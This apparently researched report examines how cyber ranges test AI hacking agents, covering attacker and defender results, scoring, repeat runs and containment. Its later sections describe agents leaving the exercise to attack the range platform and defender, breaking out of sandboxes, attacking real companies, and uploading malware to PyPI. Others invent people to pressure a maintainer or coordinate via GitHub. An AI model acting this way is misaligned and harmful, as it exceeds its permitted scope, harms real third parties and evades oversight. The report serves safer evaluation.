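| Defence | Flags captured, 6 machines | Flags captured, 30 machines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One agent guarding one machine | 4 of 6 | 18–21 of 30 |
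| One agent on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One agent managing every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

In the larger network, the defenders cut the number of captured flags to zero by blocking traffic so broadly that every server became unreachable. A working company couldn't accept that, and a Locked Shields team would lose points for the outages. The researchers counted only flags, so their figures don't distinguish a good defence from one that makes the network unusable.

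An agent guarding only one machine achieved little. In the smaller network, the attacker entered through an identical, unprotected server. In the larger one, the paper reports that such defenders kept the attacker from 30–40% of the flags, but the attacker missed a third of the flags even with no defender. The paper's summary says that defenders cut the attacker's success to 0–55%, a range that excludes these weaker arrangements.

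On CYBER RANGES, the defender had the network's documentation, its administrator passwords, access to its monitoring system and a half-hour head start. The defender used either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a small model from Alias Robotics that can run on a customer's own equipment. The attacker always used Opus 4.6.

| Scenario | Defender | Machines taken | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | None, first session | 6 | 5 h 04 min |
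| Company | None, second session | 11 | 4 h 11 min |
| Company | Opus 4.6 | 6 | 12 h 09 min |
| Company | alias2-mini | 11 | 4 h 45 min |
| Military | None, first session | 3 | 4 h 10 min |
| Military | None, all sessions | 16 | About 48 h |
| Military | Opus 4.6 | 0 | 6 h 53 min |
| Military | alias2-mini | 0 | 4 h 39 min |

The paper's claim that the attacker took 45% fewer machines against a defender in the company scenario compares 6 machines with 11. But the attacker also took only six in the first undefended session, when some workstations crashed. The longer attack time is somewhat better evidence that the defender helped. The attacker still won because the defender changed the users' passwords but not the monitoring system's factory password. That system had recorded the new passwords, and the attacker read them there.

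In the military scenario, the Opus defender noticed the attacker after 32 minutes and shut it out 16 minutes later. This is the study's most convincing defence, although the attacker had far less time than in the undefended sessions. The alias2-mini defender put its firewall rules on the wrong machine and watched the wrong part of the network. Strong passwords and other protections already in the scenario stopped the attacker instead. In the company scenario, which lacked those protections, alias2-mini locked itself out after four hours.

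The attacker was also easy to spot. Despite instructions to be stealthy, it scanned networks and guessed passwords so noisily that it set off thousands of alerts. The researchers acknowledge that this probably makes the defenders look better than they would against a quieter attacker.

When blocked, attacking agents sometimes went outside the exercise to target the OpenStack platform underneath the range and the defender's own machine, until the researchers explicitly put both off limits. In one run, the attacker found the defender's instructions on a computer the two agents shared and used the administrator passwords in them. The researchers then moved the agents to separate machines.

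### How much weight the study can bear

Each combination of defender and scenario on CYBER RANGES was tested only once, and the MHBench table also appears to give a single session for each arrangement. Agents' results vary from run to run, and the researchers say that measuring defence properly needs repeated trials. Others can repeat the MHBench tests because those scenarios are public, but the CYBER RANGES scenarios are secret, so outsiders can't check whether they were unusually easy or hard.

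The paper declares no competing interests, even though most of its authors work for the companies that sell the agent and the range. Alias Robotics uses the work in its marketing. The company's *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* calls dynamic ranges "the only viable mechanism" for preparing national defences. The finding that a small model on a customer's premises can defend a network also suits the company, which sells such a model. Still, the paper describes that model's failures in detail, which makes it more credible than the marketing.

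Newer models have also overtaken the study's attacker, so the study is out of date as a guide to the best agents. By June 2026, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 had matched Opus 4.6 on a British government set of short hacking tasks, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. A laboratory that wants to run everything inside a closed range can therefore now use an attacker of roughly the study's level.

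### Britain's state evaluator

The newest results come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models before and after release. AISI builds its own ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, even if the models were equally good, a gap at least this large in Mythos Preview's favour would arise by chance almost one time in five. Mythos Preview also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts.

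Both ranges were undefended networks where the attacker already had a way in. AISI said at the time that it could not be sure whether Mythos Preview could break into well-defended systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. AISI then built harder ranges.

The hardest range is Zero Energy, which imitates the network of an invented company whose research is commercially sensitive. The US security firm SpecterOps helped AISI to build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design. The network keeps its office, management and research systems in separate domains, gives administrators dedicated workstations, and runs software that looks for malicious activity on its machines. AISI planted a weak route in its earlier ranges but not in this one. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*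 (2026), published on 1 December, reports the first results.

| OpenAI model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The agents' only instruction was to gain administrative control of the research domain. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that they formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

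The result has important limits, most of which AISI lists. A misconfigured router let the agents reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. Zero Energy therefore shows that the models can take over a hardened network from within, but not that they can get in from the internet. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI's next version will test attacks from inside the network and from the internet separately.

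AISI had also switched off one of Windows' built-in protections, because it did not work well inside nested virtual machines, and the systems lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. The network had no cloud services or real users, and no security staff were monitoring it. The models ran without the safeguards OpenAI applies in public use, so the results reflect the models' capabilities rather than what an ordinary customer could do with them. AISI regards the results as a minimum, since a bigger budget or human help might have improved them.

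### A task list is not an intrusion

*Autonomous Adversary* (Mamun, Gaber and colleagues, 2026) examined why agents fail by testing five models on an isolated Windows company network. The researchers worked at the Canadian government's National Research Council and the University of Windsor. The agent began with limited access and had to reach a protected file. Some agents followed an expert's plan, while others made their own from background notes. In the hardest version, agents had to explore the network and plan everything themselves. A second language model checked whether each task had succeeded.

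| Who planned the attack | Best run, simpler scenario | Best run, harder scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 9 of 9 tasks | 6 of 10 |
| Agent, with background notes | 19 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Agent, without notes | 16 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

With an expert's plan, three of the five models finished the simpler scenario in 17 to 33 minutes. This suggests that planning and keeping track of the situation were harder for them than the individual steps. But the agents that wrote their own plans chose how many tasks to list, so the scores in different rows are not directly comparable.

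Task counts can also be misleading, because agents with fairly similar counts can differ in whether they succeed. The agent that completed 19 of 20 tasks succeeded even though it failed to get the administrator's password it had planned to use, because it reached the file by another route. The agent that completed 16 never reached the file.

Many failures were mundane mistakes, such as entering faulty commands, losing track of passwords, or repeating a failed step with trivial changes. MHBench had handled command errors with software that turns a model's general intentions into working commands. Mamun and colleagues left such help out so that these errors would show up in the results. Their models date from late 2025, and none of the published runs used more than about 1.25 million tokens. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million, so the failures may be due as much to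 small budgets and older models as to the limits of agents in general.

An earlier academic study, *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (Happe and Cito, 2025), showed that an agent could take over user accounts on GOAD, a freely available practice copy of a Windows company network. Happe and Cito, who work at TU Wien, a university in Vienna, released their code and logs. The Canadian researchers also released their logs, so others can check the agents' actions in both studies in a way that the secret CYBER RANGES scenarios don't allow.

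### When a range stops telling models apart

Fixed hacking puzzles are already saturated, meaning that strong models solve them so often that the scores no longer separate the models. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* cites a study in which the share of puzzles that AI agents solved rose from 6% to over 75% in twenty months. AISI had the same problem with its short tasks and now limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. Without the limit, the models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate how long a task they can handle. The limit keeps the scores comparable, but they understate what the models can do.

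Results on ranges are more mixed than the Alias Robotics paper suggests. Its own attacker missed almost half the flags on the larger Hack The Box laboratory and more than half on MHBench, so Opus 4.6 had not saturated either one. *AgentCyberRange* (June 2026), from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, introduced an open set of ranges and found that leading systems completed only part of the attacks. Their results varied widely between runs, and they often missed less obvious ways in.

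Zero Energy is stronger evidence, because it went from unsolved to always solved within one model family. AISI had spent five months building it, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected it to hold "for a lot longer" (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*). The success rate on Zero Energy still distinguishes GPT-5.6 Sol from the Astra models, but it no longer distinguishes the Astra models from each other. Time and cost do, since GPT-6.2 Astra needed less than half as much of each. A range that the newest models always solve can therefore still be used to measure efficiency, if testers record time and cost as well as success.

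AISI also plans to add active defences. Alias Robotics and its partners argue that a dynamic range will stay difficult because AI defenders improve along with AI attackers. They did not test this, as they never ran the same scenario with successive generations of models on both sides. Upgrading the defender each year would also make an attacker's scores hard to compare between years, but if testers keep the old defender, attackers may eventually learn to beat it every time.

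A defender can also make the test too hard to be useful for comparing attackers. Opus 4.6 scored zero against the strongest MHBench defences. If every attacker scores zero, the results cannot be used to rank them, just as they cannot when every attacker succeeds.

### What the national ranges have published

None of the national ranges in Estonia, the Czech Republic, Finland, Norway, Sweden, Japan, Singapore or China appears to have published a success rate for an AI intrusion agent. Several have come close. Masaryk University published scores from AICA Challenge I, but the agents competed in a simulator, not on the university's KYPO range. NTNU's attack agent broke into real machines, but it followed a plan that people had written. The AI teams at the Locked Shields exercise defended networks rather than attacking them.

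In 2026 AI agents were also part of the offensive training at Crossed Swords and one of the threats in Singapore's national exercise. Neither exercise's organisers seem to have released results. The best public figures from any government outside the United States therefore come from AISI's ranges, which it built to test AI models rather than to train people.

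## What has to change before a range built for people can test an AI agent?

Human trainees bring their own skills to a range and know where the exercise ends. An AI agent may need its developer's servers to work, may have read the solution during training, and may continue past the limits of the exercise. Before testing one, an operator therefore has to work out how the agent will reach its model, how often the test can run, how to score it, who will defend the network, who has already seen the scenario, and how to keep the agent inside the range.

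In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025), who designs ranges at the institute, describes training ranges as a good place to start. But Ghanem found that they often leave the player few choices, because each exists to teach one weakness. A real company network contains many machines that don't help an attacker get further, and much of an attacker's job is working out which ones matter. *AgentCyberRange* copies this feature, with 113 of its 156 internal machines playing no part in the intended attacks.

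Researchers have tested most prototypes on something simpler than a range. In *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security*, Happe and Cito (2025) reviewed 19 papers from 2023 to May 2025 that describe 18 AI attack tools and the testbeds used to evaluate them. Only two testbeds contained a network that the agent had to cross, and none had an active defender.

### Connecting a closed range to a hosted model

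At each step, an agent's control program sends the model a record of what the agent has observed, and the model replies with the next command. If the model is hosted, this exchange has to cross the internet, but an isolated range has no internet connection. There are three ways to solve this problem.

| Arrangement | What leaves the range | What an escaping agent meets first | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
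| Open-weight model inside the range | Nothing | The operator's own servers | Graphics processors, and usually a weaker model |
| One filtered connection to a hosted model | Everything the agent reads or types | The software that filters the connection | Checking the connection before every run |
| Range in the developer's cloud | The whole scenario | The developer's network | The range owner's control of the test |

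Running an open-weight model inside the range keeps the range isolated, but the test may then measure a less capable attacker. In the June 2026 tests on *AgentCyberRange*, GPT-5.5 completed 31.7% of the tasks that start from a foothold in the network, while the open-weight models GLM-5.1, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-2.6 completed between 5.7% and 12.2%. Newer open-weight models have since caught up with some older hosted ones, but small models can still be weak attackers. The small alias2-mini model, which was adequate as a defender in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, captured no flags when it attacked MHBench and one of 27 on the larger Hack The Box laboratory. An operator would therefore need hardware that can run a large model.

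Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends the filtered connection to outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. The sandbox should have no internet access by default, except for one connection to the model's API, the interface through which programs send requests to the model. The API keys, which identify the customer and work like passwords, should stay outside the sandbox. A relay can add the key to each request after it leaves the sandbox, so the agent never sees it.

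A relay can restrict where the traffic goes, but it cannot hide the contents from the developer, because the model has to process them. Passwords, network maps and stolen files leave the range in ordinary requests. On a range that holds NATO Secret material, this exposure alone would probably rule out the arrangement.

The relay is also software that an agent can attack. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) describes an OpenAI evaluation in which the sandbox could reach the internet only to install certain packages, through software that OpenAI hosted internally. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the models broke out by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A relay that accepts only model requests offers less to attack than one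 that fetches packages. Running the control program outside the range and sending in only its commands is safer still, because the machines inside then need no outgoing route. The developer would still receive the results.

Moving the range into the developer's cloud puts the model and its targets on neighbouring networks, but it also gives the developer the complete scenario and places an attacking agent closer to the developer's own systems. Anthropic says it runs its evaluations on dedicated infrastructure without access to sensitive internal systems or customer data. A commercial host is a possible compromise, and SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* advertises managed ranges that can run many copies at once. Neither arrangement suits a national range whose value lies in physical equipment or secret scenarios.

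Any hosted model can also refuse the task. Claude Opus 4.7 stopped 12 trials on *AgentCyberRange* for safety reasons, and the researchers excluded those trials from the model's success rate. Testers need the developer's agreement to find out what such a model could do without its safeguards.

### Fifty runs instead of five

An exercise for people produces one result per team, but an agent's result can change between runs. On one *AgentCyberRange* network, GPT-5.5 failed to break into a message server using a ready-made Metasploit attack. In another run, it wrote its own attack and succeeded.

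Happe and Cito found that researchers typically ran each model between one and six times, with a median of five, and they recommend at least five. Suppose an agent succeeds in 3 of 5 runs. A standard way to express the uncertainty is the 95% Wilson interval, which gives the range of underlying success rates reasonably compatible with the result:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

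Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of runs and z is 1.96. For 3 successes in 5 runs, the formula gives (0.984 ± 0.576) / 1.768, or 23% to 88%. For 30 in 50, it gives (0.638 ± 0.141) / 1.077, or 46% to 72%.

| Result | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 60% | 23–88% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 31–83% |
| 30 of 50 | 60% | 46–72% |
| 12 of 12 | 100% | 76–100% |

Five runs are hardly enough to distinguish an agent that usually fails from one that nearly always succeeds. Fifty runs are enough for that, but not to distinguish a 55% agent from a 65% one. The other two rows show real results. AISI recorded 6 successes in 10 runs for Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, and later 12 in 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy.

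The way researchers combine runs also affects the score. GPT-5.5 found an average of 16.1% of the web weaknesses in *AgentCyberRange* over three attempts, but 28.2% if finding a weakness at least once in three attempts counts as a success. The higher figure may suit a defender who worries about a persistent attacker, but it isn't comparable to another agent's average.

Testing an agent repeatedly takes a lot of money and time. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost and time per run on Zero Energy, 50 runs would cost about $8,400 in model use and take 770 hours one after another. Running ten sandboxes in parallel would cut the time to about 77 hours but require ten copies of the network. KYPO already gives each trainee a separate sandbox, and one server has held thirty small ones, so some ranges would mostly need to buy more hardware to run tests in parallel.

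The software also has to start and clear each copy automatically. CAGE, the program that runs *AgentCyberRange*, gives every trial its own workspace and targets, waits until the targets are ready, and cleans up afterwards. It also records why a run ended, so that a failed login to the model does not count as a failed attack. Containers, which are isolated programs sharing one operating system's core, can make these copies with little overhead. But Happe and Cito point out that containers effectively rule out Windows targets and cannot safely be used for targets with flaws in that core. AISI chose virtual machines on its own physical servers, partly for these reasons.

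A reset has to remove everything the last agent left. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes one model that saved time and money by using another model's progress on the same target. Restoring every machine from a saved copy prevents this inside the range, but agents with internet access can also leave things outside it. In AISI's July 2026 tests, one agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. Those runs were not independent, although the interval calculation assumes that they are.

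Some researchers think AI attackers' results are becoming more consistent, but the evidence is mixed. Happe had planned to spend 2026 making AI attackers more consistent. According to netidee's *LLM Agents for Offensive Security*, an interim report on his project, he dropped that aim because the newest models, including Anthropic's Mythos, had solved the problem. The Zero Energy result fits this view, but Mythos Preview failed four times in ten on an easier network.

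### Records instead of judges

The range itself has to record what the agent reached, instead of relying on human judges. At Locked Shields, people mark reports, and at Crossed Swords a blue team member could decide whether a deceptive message had worked. Fifty parallel runs would overwhelm the judges, and two judges might decide the same case differently.

A hidden flag is the simplest way to record an agent's success, because a program only has to compare the agent's answer with the flag. Ghanem objects that a flag doesn't show partial progress or whether the agent could carry data out or change a physical process. For The Last Ones, AISI's evaluators group the 32 steps of the attack into nine milestones, so an agent that stops halfway still gets a score (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026).

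*AgentCyberRange* checks the effects of an attack directly. To check an attack on a database, CAGE puts random text in the database and tests whether the agent's method can read it. It then checks that the agent used the weakness in question and not a similar one elsewhere. On the internal networks, it looks for marker files on each machine. A marker in the temporary folder shows that the agent controls an ordinary account, and one in the administrator's folder shows that it has full control of the machine.

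Only six of the 18 tools in the review came with a measure of intermediate progress. Happe and Cito recommend defining each step by its result, not by the command that should produce it. A scorer that looks for the older program name "cme" would miss an agent that uses its successor, "nxc". Happe and Cito also warn against the optional mode in Cybench, a well-known set of hacking tasks, that asks the model a question at each stage. The questions are hints, so they change the performance the tester wants to measure.

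Scoring an agent against an ordered list of steps also penalises it for finding a shortcut. For *CyScenarioBench*, Irregular, a company that tests AI models for developers, uses attack trees, which set out the conditions and dependencies of each step. A tree can include several routes to the same goal, but only those its designer has thought of.

An automatic record can correctly show that an agent succeeded but be wrong about how it did so. Only a later analysis revealed the copied answers on Hack The Box. An agent with full control of a machine could also forge a marker there, so the operator should compare the markers with network recordings made outside the machine. Testers can avoid writing all of this software themselves by using Inspect Cyber, UK AISI's open-source tool for building and running such tests, but they would still have to write and test the checks for every old exercise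 scenario.

### Defenders who do the same thing twice

Range operators already have human defenders, but people tire and learn over repeated attacks, so they can't respond the same way to fifty identical ones. Software can replace them in at least three ways.

The cheapest option is a monitor that records alerts and never reacts, like Frankenstack at Crossed Swords. It is perfectly repeatable and shows whether the agent would have been noticed, which Ghanem says is probably the first thing he would check. But it does not show how the agent responds when someone blocks it.

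A scripted defender, like the one at NTNU, always responds to the same event in the same way, and ordinary security products work similarly. After antivirus software on *AgentCyberRange* deleted a file that gave an agent its access, the agent altered the file and got back in. Some machines on that range restart periodically, so that an agent has to set up a way to regain access.

An AI defender is the most realistic opponent, but it is the hardest to repeat because it acts differently in each run. Its cost depends heavily on the number of agents. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, one Opus 4.6 agent managing all 30 machines cost $1.31 for an hour's session, while 30 separate agents cost $63. Fifty sessions would cost about $66 with one agent or $3,150 with 30, before the attacker's costs.

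Comparing attackers from different years also requires a defender that stays the same. Hosted models change, sometimes under the same name, as Mythos Preview did between AISI's tests. A tester can keep an open-weight defender unchanged, and could add a newer one once attackers always beat the original.

*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) tested automated incident-response agents on CRATE, Sweden's national cyber range. The Swedish Defence Materiel Administration had created the original scenario, and FOI staff set up and maintained the network. In principle, an attacking agent could be tested against similar defenders there.

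### Scenarios the model has not read

Happe and Cito expect every public testbed to eventually appear in training data. Some researchers have tried to avoid this by choosing vulnerabilities disclosed after a model's training ended. This approach excludes the old weaknesses common in company networks, and it fails if attackers discussed a flaw before its official disclosure.

Happe and Cito would randomise the usernames, machine names, passwords and file locations each time. They would also put canaries, distinctive pieces of text, in the scenario and its documentation. If a model can reproduce a canary, the scenario was probably in its training data. Canaries reveal this problem but don't prevent it, and a model that has memorised the route through a scenario could still follow it after the details are randomised.

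Generating whole networks automatically would also vary the route through them. Ghanem doubts that generators can yet produce a coherent story, in which, for example, a document on one machine reveals the layout of another part of the network. AISI therefore designs its ranges by hand, which is slow.

Keeping scenarios secret also has drawbacks. Outsiders cannot check the results, as with the CYBER RANGES scenarios, and three of the papers in the review described their tasks so loosely that nobody could rebuild them. Public contests record how long human players took, whereas AISI has to recruit people to attempt its private tasks. A closed service can also shut down. Hack The Box discontinued Battlegrounds, its live attack-and-defence contest, so nobody can now repeat the studies that used it.

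Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai published the *AgentCyberRange* scenarios and software. Others can repeat their results today, but the scenarios will become less useful as new models train on them.

A national range could publish its scenario format, its scoring software and a few example scenarios, and keep the other scenarios private until it retires them. It would then need a steady supply of new ones. If the agent runs on a hosted model, the model's developer receives whatever the agent reads during the test, so the range operator would need a written promise that the developer will not train on it.

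### Keeping the agent inside

The July 2026 incidents involved three different failures of containment. OpenAI's models broke out of a restricted sandbox, Claude models used a connection that nobody knew was open, and in the third case AISI had opened the connection on purpose.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its evaluation runs and found six in which Claude gained access to real organisations' systems. All six took place in an environment run by Irregular. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the environment was connected to the internet, although the models were told in their instructions that it was not. In four runs the fictional target shared its name with a real website, and the model attacked the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of its data. In another, a model uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public registry of Python programs,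 and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour.

UK AISI wanted its agents to be able to download tools, as a human attacker would. Its *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent invented several people to pressure an open-source maintainer to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. According to OpenAI (2026), the instructions named the networks the agents could attack but did not explain how they could use the internet. Three days after the behaviour began, AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic and stopped the evaluation within about an hour.

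Anthropic's guidance of August 2026 responds to these failures with four precautions besides isolation:

1. Before the test, the model looks for flaws in the sandbox and then tries to escape from it, without internet access and under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox.
2. The testers confirm that the task has a solution. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going outside the task.
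3. The prompt gives limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and not as claims that may turn out to be false ("You do not have internet access").
4. A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and traffic during the run. If the agent leaves the agreed scope, the monitor ends the run and alerts a person.

UK AISI reached similar conclusions and will now require a reason each time it allows internet access. Neither organisation has published measurements of how well the new precautions work.

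The monitor needs a careful definition of scope, because a good attacker probes every system within reach. A rule based on addresses would stop fewer valid runs than one based on aggressive behaviour. A range with a copied internet, like RGCE, could also let agents download tools without a real connection, though its staff would have to add the tools to the copy. Reading the logs afterwards cannot replace a live monitor. Anthropic, for example, later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in transcripts that its first automated search had missed.

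It is less clear who should pay for damage. Anthropic says it is approaching the repairs as if it were solely responsible, although it also describes checks that Irregular could have made. Approaching repairs this way is sensible, but it does not settle a claim for damages. OpenAI's list of topics for its planned review of outside testing includes scope, isolation, credentials, monitoring, stop conditions and incident reporting, but not compensation.

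National ranges have rules written for human users. NICT, for instance, makes StarBED's users pay for damage they cause deliberately or through negligence. If an agent does something its testers neither ordered nor expected, the parties could dispute whether anyone was negligent. Those parties may include the state that owns the range, the body that runs it, the laboratory and the model's developer. Their contract should name who checks the isolation before each session, who can stop a run at night, who informs any victims and who compensates them.
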